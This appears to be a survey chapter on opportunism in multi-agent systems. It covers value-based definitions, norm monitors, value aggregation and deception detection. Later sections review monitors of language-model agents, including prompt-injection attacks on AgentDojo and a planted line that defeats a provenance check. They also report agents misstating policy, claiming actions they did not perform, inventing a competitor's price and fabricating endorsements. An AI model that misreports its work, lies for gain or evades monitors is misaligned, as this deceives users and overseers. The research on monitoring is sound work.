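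This definition leaves out some people who seem to be victims. Suppose a buyer cares most about having a beautiful cup, then about not paying for a leaking one, and then about not paying too much. A seller conceals a crack and charges double. The sale promotes the buyer's most important value, so by this definition it is not opportunistic, however many lower values it demotes. Most people would say the seller cheated this buyer, who does care about leaks. If the three values were instead given weights of 4, 3 and 2, the sale would count as a loss, because the two demoted values together outweigh the promoted one.

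Luo and colleagues mention that an agent could take all the changes into account, but they prefer the ranking because opportunists "ignore (rather than consider less)" the interests of others. The ranking doesn't quite capture this, because a seller who ranks other people's interests last will still respect them when nothing ranked higher is at stake, whereas a seller who ignored them would leave them off the list. The ranking also applies to every agent in the system, including buyers who have never exploited anyone.

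Another limitation comes from treating values as true or false. "I have been paid" is equally true after a payment of $1 and a payment of $1,000. A modeller can distinguish the amounts with a series of values such as "I have at least $10" and "I have at least $20", but this makes the list of values much longer. Ties are also a problem, because Luo and colleagues treat two equally important values as one. A parent who cares equally about the health of two children would have the single value "both children are healthy". If one child is already ill, that value is false, so the other child falling ill cannot demote it.

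In the thesis, Luo gives a different reason for avoiding utilities, which is that not everything can be evaluated with numbers. People certainly find it easier to rank their values than to give each one a weight. Luo also distinguishes values from goals. Earning €1,000 next month is a goal, while honesty is a value because it lasts and applies in many situations. However, the seller's "value" in the cup example is having money from this sale, which looks a lot like a goal. The distinction matters because the model assumes that all agents know each other's value systems. This assumption is more plausible for lasting commitments than for what a particular customer wants from a particular cup.

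### Agents with the same values

These definitions imply that two agents with identical value systems cannot be opportunistic towards each other. Both agents go down the same list, so they stop at the same value, and one action cannot both promote and demote it.

The theorem requires identical values, so it does not show that similar agents are safe with each other. Suppose a seller and a buyer each care only about their own money. The seller's value is "the seller has the money" and the buyer's is "the buyer has the money", so a payment makes one true and the other false. Their values would be identical only if both wanted the same person to have the money, so being equally selfish does not make them safe with each other.

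The mistake is especially easy to make with software. A marketplace might run every buyer and seller on the same language model, with the same instruction to get the best deal for its owner. But "its owner" refers to a different person in each copy, so the theorem does not apply. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested bargaining agents that ran on the same model as their counterparts and still misled them. The theorem would apply to a team of warehouse robots that all had the same list, with "every order has left on time" at the top and no separate interests below it.

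Agents with different values can also be safe from each other if their values don't clash. Luo, Meyer and Knobbout later called two value systems compatible with respect to an action if the action does not promote one agent's most important changed value while demoting the other's. The seller and the buyer who wants the cup only for decoration are compatible. Compatibility rules out opportunism, but only because the definition of opportunism already requires such a clash.

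Compatibility across every possible action would be more useful to a designer, but it is nearly as demanding as requiring identical values. Suppose two agents' ranked lists of values match down to some point, where the first agent has *p* and the second has *q*. An action that makes *p* true and *q* false, without changing anything ranked higher, benefits the first agent and harms the second. If such actions are always available, only agents that rank the same things in the same order are compatible across all actions. In practice, a market offers far fewer actions, so the designer may have more success limiting what agents can do than matching their values.

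### Norms as shared values

When the injured party is a whole group, Luo's 2017 model uses the group's norms as its shared values. The model pairs each situation with a set of ideal alternatives. An action is obligatory if it occurs in all of these alternatives, permitted if it occurs in at least one, and forbidden if it occurs in none. By definition, an obligatory action promotes the shared values and a forbidden action demotes them, whatever the consequences.

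In the situation calculus, a situation is a history of everything that has happened, and the definition relies on this. A forbidden sale of a cup and a gift of the same cup lead to different situations, even if everything else is the same. In a model whose states record only present facts, the sale and the gift could lead to the same state, and comparing states would not reveal which one had demoted the social value.

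Luo also proves that anyone who is opportunistic towards the group knows that the action is forbidden. Opportunists must know that their action demotes the social value, and in this model that is the same as knowing that it is forbidden. A seller who breaks a rule they don't know about is therefore not opportunistic towards the market, though the same sale may be opportunistic towards the buyer.

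Identifying values with norms gives a monitor explicit rules to check, which a value such as fairness does not provide. However, people can break a norm to serve the value behind it. Suppose a marketplace forbids sellers to contact buyers outside the platform, in order to protect buyers from fraud. If a seller ships a cup, then discovers that it has a dangerously sharp edge and phones the buyer with a warning, the seller demotes the social value according to the model. People can also obey a norm while defeating its purpose. Suppose the marketplace requires sellers to label each item "new" or "used" so that buyers know what they are getting. A seller who labels a cracked but unused cup "new" promotes the social value according to the model, even though the label misleads the buyer.

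The phone call is a less serious problem for the theory than the misleading label. A seller who calls only to protect the buyer does not intend to gain, so the call is not opportunistic anyway. The misleading label is the kind of case that worried Williamson, in which one side keeps to the letter of an agreement while violating its spirit. The buyer can still complain on the basis of their own values, but the model cannot represent the seller as having acted against the marketplace's values. Luo writes that norms reflect the values of a system, which seems right, but norms can also distort those values.

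Other researchers distinguish norms from values and derive norms from them. In 2018, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues started with a set of moral values, a society's partial preferences among them, a list of candidate norms, and how much each norm promotes each value. They expressed the choice of norms as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that existing software can solve, and accounted for relationships between norms that could make the chosen set inconsistent. Under this approach, a norm can fail to promote its value well.

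*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) evaluates single actions. An action has two scores between −1 and 1 for each value, one for doing it in a given context and one for not doing it. At the scene of a traffic accident, for example, helping scores 1 for benevolence and not helping scores −1. A modeller could use these scores to record that a forbidden phone call serves the value behind the prohibition. The modeller could also use the score for not acting to represent sellers whose only misconduct is silence.

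### Combining the values of people who disagree

Deriving norms from a society's values requires knowing what those values are, and the members of a society disagree. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* treats this as a problem of distance. In the general form that Abia Alonso and colleagues give, the combined value system is the one that minimises

(Σᵢ *d*(*V*, *V*ᵢ)^*p*)^(1/*p*)

where *V*ᵢ is the value system of person *i*, *d* measures how far apart two value systems are, and the number *p* sets the ethical principle. With *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance, which these researchers call utilitarian. As *p* grows, large distances count for more. With *p* = ∞, only the largest distance matters, so the method protects whoever is worst represented.

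The choice of *p* can greatly change the combined weight. Suppose nine people give security a weight of 0.2 and one person gives it 0.8. The combined weight is 0.2 for *p* = 1, 0.26 for *p* = 2 and 0.5 for *p* = ∞. The dissenter has no influence when *p* = 1 and as much as the other nine together when *p* = ∞. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend *p* = 1 when many people have taken part and they represent the population well. They recommend *p* = ∞ for decisions that matter a great deal to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. Values in between could correct for low turnout, which tends to favour the wealthy. For example, only about 6.5% of residents voted on the Paris participatory budget in 2023.

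The word "utilitarian" can be misleading here. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn that the utilitarian setting ignores minorities, while *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) warns that utilitarian sums favour minorities with strong opinions. Both warnings are right because they concern different sums. Minimising total distance in the security example gives the median, which stays the same however extreme the dissenter becomes. A sum of utilities does not limit a dissenter's influence in this way. Suppose one policy gives nine people 2 units each and a tenth person 1, while another gives the nine 1 unit each and the tenth 11. The sum favours the second policy by 20 to 19. The Nash product, which multiplies the utilities, favours the first by 512 to 11.

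According to *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025), John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a positive weighted sum is the only rule for combining individual utilities that meets certain standard conditions of rationality. But the theorem does not determine how much weight each person should get.

Combining values also creates a new opportunity for opportunism, because people know their own values better than the system does and can misreport them. In the security example with *p* = ∞, the dissenter could report a weight of 1 instead of 0.8 and move the result from 0.5 to 0.6. With *p* = 1, the same exaggeration would not change the result. The setting that best protects outliers therefore also rewards people for pretending to be outliers, which is a serious drawback when agents are self-interested.

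### Several agreements instead of one

A group may not need a single set of values. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let agents form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each agent has a limit on how far an agreement may depart from its own values. At every step, agents move towards their neighbours' positions while their own original values pull them back, and two agents lose their connection if their positions end up too far apart. The agreements cover both the weights of the values and what people take each value to mean for each option.

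The team applied this method to 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The loosest limit produced one group, an intermediate one produced eight, and the tightest produced 45, many with a single member. With eight groups, having the municipality become the country's supplier of sustainable energy was the best option for one group and the worst for another. A similar analysis of 36 European countries produced two groups at the intermediate limit, one more religious and mostly in Eastern Europe, the other more permissive and mostly in Western Europe.

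Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were much better off under eight agreements than under a single one, but their measure makes this almost inevitable. It defines a person's utility as closeness to that person's original values, so everyone would get a perfect score if they all kept their own values and made no agreements. The researchers also set the Dutch participants' limits from the distances in the data instead of letting the participants choose them. The eight agreements describe the disagreement well but don't remove it, because a municipality that can build only one energy system still has to decide which group to disappoint.

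### Learning values from choices

All these methods require information about what each person values, and few people have written it down. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) infers it from the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The paper assumes that three values guided the choices (saving time, saving money and comfort) and that each traveller preferred the route with the higher weighted sum of the three. A single set of weights accounted for 80.7% of the choices, and three sets for 84.5%. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost.

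Chance would give about 50%, so the method learned something. But going from one group to three adds less than four percentage points, and part of the result comes from how the researchers defined comfort. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. When these two conflicted, as they did in 28% of cases, the model could rank either route as more comfortable. The single set of weights put almost all the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that this gap in the definition may have contributed. The "comfort" the model learned may partly be whatever best explained people's choices.

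Even with three groups, the model gets more than one choice in seven wrong, and these are simple choices between trains. Such errors would matter when monitoring for opportunism, because whether a sale harmed a buyer depends on what that buyer wanted from the cup. The typical values of similar customers are only a rough guide to this. A buyer who wanted a decoration could easily be grouped with people who wanted something to drink from.

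*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's earlier method to sequences of actions. In one test, simulated firefighters balance professionalism, which means following best practice, against saving lives whatever the consequences. This separates a norm from the value behind it, which the 2017 model of opportunism cannot do. The learned value systems matched 96.8% of the simulated firefighters' preferences, compared with 92.2% for an existing algorithm. In a driving simulation with 14 value systems, the new method found only four to six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences.

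These results are for artificial agents whose preferences the researchers generated from weighted sums, the form the method assumes. They show that the method can recover such values where they exist, but the driving test shows that it can also merge groups that really differ. The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the counterexample of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. An average of the two might be a meaning that nobody holds. They suggest splitting the value into public and personal security, or getting people to discuss it first. A citizen panel could also draft the shared values itself, though such discussions are prone to groupthink and may turn out differently each time.

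Whatever the value of *p*, somebody also has to decide who belongs to the group. A group of only the vending machine operators in the price cartel might have a norm against undercutting, but a group that also included their customers would be more likely to forbid the cartel.

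## Monitors that infer an action from its effects

An electronic market with settled norms can run a program to watch for violations. The program cannot apply the original definition of opportunism, because that depends on what the seller knows and intends. The program may detect only that a cup has changed hands, not the sale itself. Luo and colleagues therefore redefined opportunism in 2016 in terms that a monitor could check, and asked when the states before and after an action are enough to identify it.

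### A definition without mental states

In this framework, a norm is a set of forbidden transitions, where a transition consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The designers of the system may choose any set they like. An empty set forbids nothing, and a large one may leave an agent with no permitted action at all. If η is the norm and *s*′ is the state that follows when agent *i* does *a* in state *s*, then

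Opportunism(η, *a*) holds in *s* exactly when (*s*, *a*, *s*′) ∈ η and *s* <ᵢ *s*′

The definition now requires that the action break the norm and promote the agent's own value, and it no longer mentions the buyer. A market presumably forbids the sale of cracked cups because such sales tend to harm buyers, so the monitor doesn't have to establish what a particular buyer knew or lost.

This makes the definition too broad in some cases. A buyer may know about the crack and want the cup as a cheap plant pot, but the sale still breaks the norm and earns the seller money. The market could reduce this problem by forbidding the sale of cracked cups only when the listing doesn't mention the crack, since it can check its own listings but not what buyers know.

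No wording of the norm lets a monitor recover the seller's intention. Luo and colleagues assume that agents always break norms on purpose, and give speeding as an example. Speeding suits this assumption because a driver has a speedometer and can nearly always tell, whereas someone packing a crate of cups has nothing comparable. The assumption amounts to what lawyers call strict liability, under which the seller answers for the crack whether or not they knew about it. This policy has some merit because it removes the excuse of deliberate ignorance. But an alarm then means only that somebody broke a rule and profited, which may be true of a careless packer too.

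### What a state monitor can detect

The basic component is a state monitor, which checks whether a fact φ holds in a state. Its definition copies the definition of knowledge, with the monitor as an onlooker:

*m*(φ) holds in *s* exactly when φ holds in every state that the monitor cannot tell apart from *s*

Suppose a camera points at the seller's shelf but cannot distinguish a cracked cup from a sound one. The camera therefore detects that the seller has a cup, but not whether the cup is cracked.

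By definition, whatever the monitor detects is true, but it can miss things that are true, such as a crack. Luo also assumes that state checks are perfect, which is a much stronger condition. A monitor that could not tell any two states apart would still satisfy the definition. It would detect only statements that are true in every state, so it would never catch a violation, even though everything it detected would be true. The claims of perfect detection below therefore need the further assumption that the monitor can determine whether each fact the norm depends on is true.

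### Three forms of norm

The monitor cannot see actions, so it works from descriptions of them. Each description gives a precondition, which must hold for anyone to perform the action, and an effect. If the action is dropping a glass, the precondition is holding the glass and the effect is that the glass is broken. Here *pre* and *post* stand for the precondition and effect, and *x* stands for the unseen action that the monitor is trying to judge. What the monitor has to check depends on what the norm forbids.

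The simplest norm forbids a result ψ in a context φ, however anyone brings it about. Luo's example is keeping a light on while everybody is asleep, whether the light comes from a flashlight, a lamp or a candle. The monitor checks the context before the action and the result after it:

*m*(φ) ∧ ⟨*x*⟩*m*(ψ)

A more common norm forbids an action *a* in a context φ, such as smoking in a no-smoking area. Now it matters what the person did. Before the action, the monitor checks that the context holds and that *a* was possible. Afterwards, it checks for the effect of *a*:

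*m*(φ ∧ *pre*) ∧ ⟨*x*⟩*m*(*post*)

A norm can also forbid an action in a context only if it has a certain result. Luo's example is a Chinese rule against buying a house on a mortgage for people who already own one. The monitor then has to check everything:

*m*(φ ∧ *pre*) ∧ ⟨*x*⟩*m*(ψ ∧ *post*)

This last norm is the narrowest because it specifies the most. A monitor that detects a violation of this norm would also detect a violation of the corresponding norm that leaves out the result, and of the one that leaves out the action. Monitoring this norm also takes the most resources because it requires extra checks.

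The framework accounts for the agent's value without mentioning it in any formula. It requires the facts checked before the action to imply that the value is unfulfilled, and the facts checked afterwards to imply that it is fulfilled. If the seller's value is having the money for this cup, the facts checked before must include "the seller has not received the money" and those checked afterwards must include "the seller has received it".

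### When detection is exact

When a norm forbids a result, detection is exact if the monitor can determine the relevant facts. The norm depends only on those facts, so the monitor doesn't need to work out which action took place.

For a norm that forbids an action, the monitor can be wrong even if it checks every fact correctly. Suppose two actions are available in the context, one forbidden and one harmless, and both fit the same before-and-after pair. When someone performs the harmless action, every check succeeds and the monitor raises a false alarm. If only the forbidden action fits and every check succeeds, the agent must have performed that action, and the facts already imply that the agent gained by it, so the alarm is correct. The monitor avoids false alarms exactly when no other available action fits the pair. This condition is easier to meet when the norm also specifies a result,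 because the monitor needs to consider only the actions that lead to that result.

Luo claims that under this condition the monitor also catches every violation, but for that it would also need pairs that cover all the ways of performing the forbidden action. The framework allows one action to have several pairs, since its effect may depend on the circumstances. If a seller hands a cracked cup over the counter, the buyer has it right after the sale, but if the seller posts it, a courier has it first. A monitor that checks only whether the buyer has the cup after the sale misses the second case, even if no other action fits the pair it uses.

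Uniqueness is hard to achieve because, as Luo points out, different computer programs, probably infinitely many, can have the same input and output. Luo and colleagues warn against a pair whose two conditions are always true, because every action available in the context would set off the alarm. Their requirement that the facts imply a gain already excludes that pair, but the warning is still useful for any vague description.

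The framework also assumes that the acting agent is known. Its model allows one action at a time and labels each transition with its agent. If several people could have left the light on, comparing two states shows that somebody broke the norm but not who did. Luo suggests adding information about what each agent can do, which would at least rule out anyone who couldn't have reached the switch.

### Selling a cup, giving it away and selling a sound one

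A norm might forbid selling a cracked cup in any context. The monitor could start by checking that the seller has the cup beforehand and the buyer has it afterwards. Giving the cup away also meets both conditions, so the monitor would flag a seller who gave a cracked cup to a friend.

Luo solves this by also checking the money. Before a sale, the seller has the cup and has not been paid. Afterwards, the buyer has the cup and the seller has the money. A gift would not match these states, so the only possible action is selling the cracked cup, and detection is exact.

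However, the example works only because selling and giving away a cracked cup are the only two actions in it. An ordinary shop also sells sound cups:

| | Cup goes to the buyer | Money goes to the seller | Cup is cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the cracked cup | yes | yes | yes |
| Give the cracked cup away | yes | no | yes |
| Sell a sound cup | yes | yes | no |

The first and third rows differ only in the last column, so a monitor that checks only the location of the cup and the money would raise an alarm at every honest sale. If one cup in fifty is cracked, 49 of every 50 alarms would be false.

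Adding "the cup is cracked" to the facts that the monitor checks beforehand would solve this only if the monitor could inspect cups. If it cannot, it never detects a crack and so never raises the alarm. The market must then choose between this monitor and the one without the added check, which accuses everybody.

Waiting for complaints doesn't fully solve this. If a buyer reports a crack three days after the sale, the seller may have shipped a cracked cup, or the courier or the buyer may have dropped it. As before, several actions fit the same pair of states. A market could settle the question by sending every cup through its own warehouse and filling it with water, but then it could tell the buyer about the crack directly.

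This is a serious limitation, because hidden defects are the standard case of opportunism. The seller can exploit the crack only because it is hard to see, and defects that are hard for the buyer to see are often hard for the market to detect too. The framework is better suited to violations with visible effects, such as taking the money and never shipping anything.

### Whose gain?

Because the checked facts must imply a gain, every violation that the monitor can detect benefits the violator, so the second half of the definition never excludes anything. In practice, the monitor detects certain norm violations, all of which the designer has decided in advance are profitable.

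That decision requires knowledge of the agent's values, and Luo concedes that the value system is still a black box in this framework. Suppose a seller ranks honesty above money but sells a cracked cup anyway, under pressure from an employer. The sale demotes the value this seller ranks highest among those it changes, so it isn't opportunistic by the definition. A monitor built on the assumption that the seller cares most about money would still flag it. Money is a reasonable guess for most sellers in most markets, but the designer has to specify it carefully. If the value were defined as "the seller has money", it would already be true of anyone who had made an earlier sale, so the monitor would never detect a change.

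### Monitors that can be undecided

In the framework above, a monitor either raises the alarm or doesn't. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013), allows a third verdict. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a norm is the set of runs that the designers find acceptable. When the actual run is *r*, the monitor narrows the possibilities to a set *m*(*r*) of runs that might have occurred. It reports a violation if every run in the set breaks the norm, compliance if every run obeys it, and "indifference" if the set contains some of each.

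Bulling and colleagues call a monitor correct if its set of candidate runs always includes the actual run. It is sound if every violation it reports is real, complete if it reports every real violation, and sufficient if it is both. A correct monitor is always sound, because it reports a violation only when every candidate run breaks the norm, and the actual run is one of them. It can still miss violations. If it cannot inspect cups, its verdict on every sale is indifference, so it is no more useful for catching a dishonest seller than a monitor that reports every sale as a violation.

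Several weak monitors can be much better than one. In an example from the same paper, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The norm gives priority to the car from the right and forbids both to be on the narrow stretch at once. One simple monitor checks whether the car from the left gets across while the other is still waiting or crossing, but it misses the case where both cars enter and leave together. Three other monitors each check for one of the three ways the car from the left can enter wrongly. Each of the three misses some violations, but together they detect every violation without flagging anything else.

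Combining monitors leaves only the runs that none of them rules out, so for two monitors the combined set is the intersection *m*₁(*r*) ∩ *m*₂(*r*). Together, *n* monitors that each check one yes-or-no condition can sort runs into as many as 2ⁿ classes. For example, a payment record and a delivery record together show that a seller took the money and shipped nothing, which neither record shows alone.

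But adding monitors will not reveal the crack if none of them can inspect the cup. When the seller has sold a cracked cup, each monitor still considers it possible that the cup was sound, so the run with the sound cup is in every monitor's set and therefore in their intersection. In general, a monitor is sufficient exactly when it never puts a run that breaks the norm in the same class as one that obeys it. The uniqueness condition applies the same idea to a single action.

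A designer can check in advance whether a monitor is good enough. Bulling and colleagues prove that this check is PSPACE-complete, so it needs a manageable amount of memory but may take impractically long on large systems. Checking a combination of monitors is in the same complexity class.

Luo cites a paper by Bulling and colleagues for readers who doubt that state checks are perfect. The paper helps with monitors that detect too little, but not much with monitors that report things that aren't there. All the monitors that Bulling and colleagues build from logical formulas are correct by construction, and they leave incorrect ones to future work. Neither framework therefore covers a scanner that sometimes reports a crack in an intact cup.

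### Filling in unseen actions

A monitor that observes only some actions can sometimes infer the others from their effects. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such simulated robots that move between offices through corridors, only some of which have cameras. A norm forbids robots to enter an occupied office. In their example, one robot starts in office *e* while another is in office *a*. No camera records the first robot's first move, but one then records it leaving *a*. Since a robot makes one move at a time, it must have gone from *e* to *a*, which was occupied.

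The monitor can also detect a violation without identifying what an unseen robot did, if every move open to the robot would have broken the norm. Criado and Such call this a discovered violation, as opposed to an identified one. The 2013 framework likewise requires all the candidates to be violations.

With cameras on 40% of the corridors, a monitor that used only the moves it saw detected 31% of violations. Reconstructing the moves it did not see raised this to 52%, of which 12 percentage points were discovered violations. These figures are for a fast approximate method that handled up to 250 robots. An exhaustive method did about equally well in small simulations but was too slow for most of the large ones.

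The benefit of reconstruction depends heavily on how many actions the agents can choose from. In another set of simulations, with randomly generated actions and norms, the approximate method detected 98% of violations when there were two possible actions, compared with 53% for the monitor without reconstruction. With 128 possible actions, the rates were 39% and 31%. This fits the uniqueness condition, because more actions mean more ways to explain the same change, and markets offer a great many actions. These rates are probably optimistic for deliberate cheating, because the simulated agents acted at random, whereas an opportunist has a reason to pick a violation that looks innocent.

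If the monitor can't be improved, the market can change the norm. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan propose replacing a norm that the monitor cannot check with the closest one that it can check perfectly. A market might replace "do not sell cracked cups" with "do not sell a cup without a photograph of its underside". The new rule forbids some harmless sales and permits some bad ones, such as sales of cups with cracks too fine to photograph, but the market can tell whether a seller has followed it. Criado and Such object that such changes are not always possible, because marketplaces such as eBay and Amazon cannot rewrite trading law to suit their monitors. Marketplaces can still add rules of their own.

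### Recognising patterns in streams of events

A monitor often needs more evidence than a single pair of states, and much of the relevant evidence arrives late. Luo compares the opportunism monitor to event recognition, in which a program infers significant events from simpler ones, such as a fire from changes in temperature. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) describes such a system, RTEC, which reads a stream of time-stamped events and applies rules that specify when a condition begins and ends. It can also revise its conclusions when data arrive late or need correction.

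For the cracked cup, one rule could open a case against a sale when the buyer reports a crack within a week of delivery, and another could close the case when the seller gives a refund. Luo's fuller definition requires that the opportunist never make up for the loss. These rules would capture that condition, which a comparison of two states leaves out. If a refund were recorded late, the system would withdraw the case retroactively.

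Researchers have applied RTEC to city traffic, video feeds and shipping, and it kept up with large data streams in real time in each case, according to *The Complex Event Recognition Group* (2018). The overview also describes a probabilistic version, in which a conclusion becomes more likely each time its starting conditions recur. This suits complaints better than a strict rule does. One cracked cup may be the courier's fault, but if a seller's cups arrive cracked week after week while other sellers' cups travel safely with the same courier, the damage needs another explanation. That explanation could still be careless packing rather than opportunism.

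Writing the rules takes expertise in both the market and the logic. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) explores having language models write such rules for RTEC.

### Before-and-after checks on language-model agents

Evaluations of language-model agents have recently made the state monitor practical, mostly without reference to the work on opportunism. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) gave nine models 224 office tasks in copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They recorded the complete database before and after each task and compared the two records instead of judging the agent's actions. An agent failed the task if it caused a side effect, meaning any addition, deletion or modification that the task did not call for, except in fields such as timestamps that the evaluators chose to ignore.

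This is close to a norm that forbids a very long list of results. The state checks are nearly perfect because the evaluators built the environment and can read all of it. *ClawsBench* (2026) takes the same approach and notes that the scores don't vary from one grading to the next, as they can when a language model does the grading. Such checks are harder in real markets, where no database records the cracks that sellers don't disclose.

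Comparing databases also misses actions that leave the database unchanged, such as reading a private file or lying to a customer. It also misses the deletion of a document that the agent later restores. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore counts every unauthorised change in the log of an agent's actions, even when the agent completed the task. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks such logs against rules about the order of actions, and gives an example of two runs that reached identical answers through different sequences of actions.

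*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes contained some violation, such as misstating the company's policy or claiming an action that the agent had not carried out. GPT-5 did most of the judging, including of its own runs, although the researchers also analysed 131 cases by hand. Many of these violations were probably mistakes, and the study does not establish that the agents gained by them. But opportunism often consists of this kind of misinformation. When Claude Opus 5.5 obtained cheap soda by inventing a competitor's price, for example, a comparison of databases would have shown the low price but not the lie.

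### What the logs leave out

A monitor with access to an agent's log can see actions directly, so identifying them should no longer be a problem. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of this. It checks recorded runs from existing security benchmarks against five general rules written in a temporal logic, which can express conditions on what happened earlier. Each rule requires some form of approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information outside the organisation. In one run, the agent searched a database, read an entry, obtained confirmation and deleted the entry, so the monitor raised no alarm. In another, the agent exported data with no approval in the log, and the monitor raised the alarm.

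AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, includes attacks that hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

The monitor flagged both approved and unapproved payments because AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals, so it could not tell the two apart. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done just as well. The logic was not at fault, since four separate implementations of the rules flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks on a second benchmark, STAC.

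The timing of the alarms also limits their usefulness. In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, the monitor raised the alarm before the final harmful action, typically one step before. In another 17.7%, it raised the alarm only at that action, and in the remaining 29.9% it never did.

Rules based on where information came from did better. A payment is more suspicious if the account number came from an incoming email than if the agent found it by looking up a known payee. But an attacker can write in some of the places the monitor checks for this origin. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The team fixed this by accepting an origin only if the log tied it to the lookup that produced it, which didn't reduce detection or increase false alarms.

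This result bears on the assumption of perfect state checks. The formal framework treats the monitor's errors as limits on what it can see and assumes that the monitored agents do nothing to mislead it. But sellers who can exploit a buyer's ignorance also have reason to exploit the market's, for example by forging an inspection certificate that the monitor relies on. The agents in AgentDojo were manipulated and weren't seeking their own gain, so the detection rates don't carry over to opportunism, although the same vulnerability is present there.

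Even with a complete log, a monitor must judge whether an action breaks a norm, which is difficult when the norm is in ordinary language. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language-model agents compete in three simulated settings, including a social network where they advertised products under rules against deceptive claims. This comes close to the monitor's definition of opportunism, since some agents broke the rules, for example by inventing endorsements, while competing for votes. A model read each agent's last three rounds of actions and returned 0 for no violation, 1 for a clear violation and 0.5 if it was uncertain, much like the verdict of indifference. Ye and Steinhardt counted only a score of 1 as a violation. The verdicts agreed with those of a more expensive model for 81 to 89% of agents, and where they differed, the cheaper model tended to miss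 violations. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right, because both may overlook the same convincing lie.

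## Monitors that look for deception

A state monitor can establish that a cracked cup was sold, but it cannot distinguish a cheat from a careless packer, because it has no evidence about what the seller knew. A lie detector estimates whether a speaker believes what they are saying, using their words, behaviour or bodily signals, or the internal activity of a language model if that is the speaker. If a seller writes "no defects" and a good detector indicates that they believed otherwise, they were probably not just careless. But the detector provides no evidence about the cup itself, or about who gained and who lost.

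### Lies without opportunism, and opportunism without lies

The seller in the usual example may keep quiet about the crack, which leaves a detector with no statement to judge. A seller can also mislead with the truth, such as by describing a cracked cup as "never used". Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect only statements that a language model believes to be false, and deliberately exclude true but misleading ones. Research on people has a similar gap. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on automatically detecting deception from text and found that 64% dealt with fabrication. They call for more work on omissions and denials.

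People also tell many lies that exploit nobody. A guest might praise an ugly cup to please its owner. A seller haggling over a cup might say "I can't go below $10" when they would take $8, and the buyer might still be glad to have it at $10.

In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) count a statement as deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a seller who wrongly thinks a cup is cracked and tells the buyer it is sound is being deceptive, even though the cup is sound.

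A market can make a detector work on silent sellers by asking them a direct question, such as "Do you know of any defect in this cup?" They then have to admit to the crack, lie about it or refuse to answer. Some of the detectors for language models described below also rely on direct questions. A good detector will still flag harmless lies along with harmful ones.

### How well people detect lies

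Unaided, people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who worked in real time without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they tended to believe speakers. Experiments in this field nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths, as *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, points out, but few real markets have such an even split.

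Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than anyone else. People who were more confident in their judgments were no more accurate either.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concludes that people rarely look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, when judging whether someone is lying. The main problem is that liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly that even the right signs reveal little. Changing the interview should therefore help more than training the interviewer, and some evidence supports this. According to the 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues, questioning that makes lying more mentally demanding leads to about 71% accuracy, compared with 56%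 for standard interviews. Simplifying the judgement may also help. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) describes research in which judges who relied only on how detailed a story was were right 59 to 79% of the time.

### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and similar signals while someone answers questions. The most common version, the comparison question test, mixes questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions that nearly everyone will answer untruthfully or with some doubt, such as whether they have ever misled anybody. The theory is that guilty people react more strongly to the questions about the matter under investigation, and innocent people to the comparison questions.

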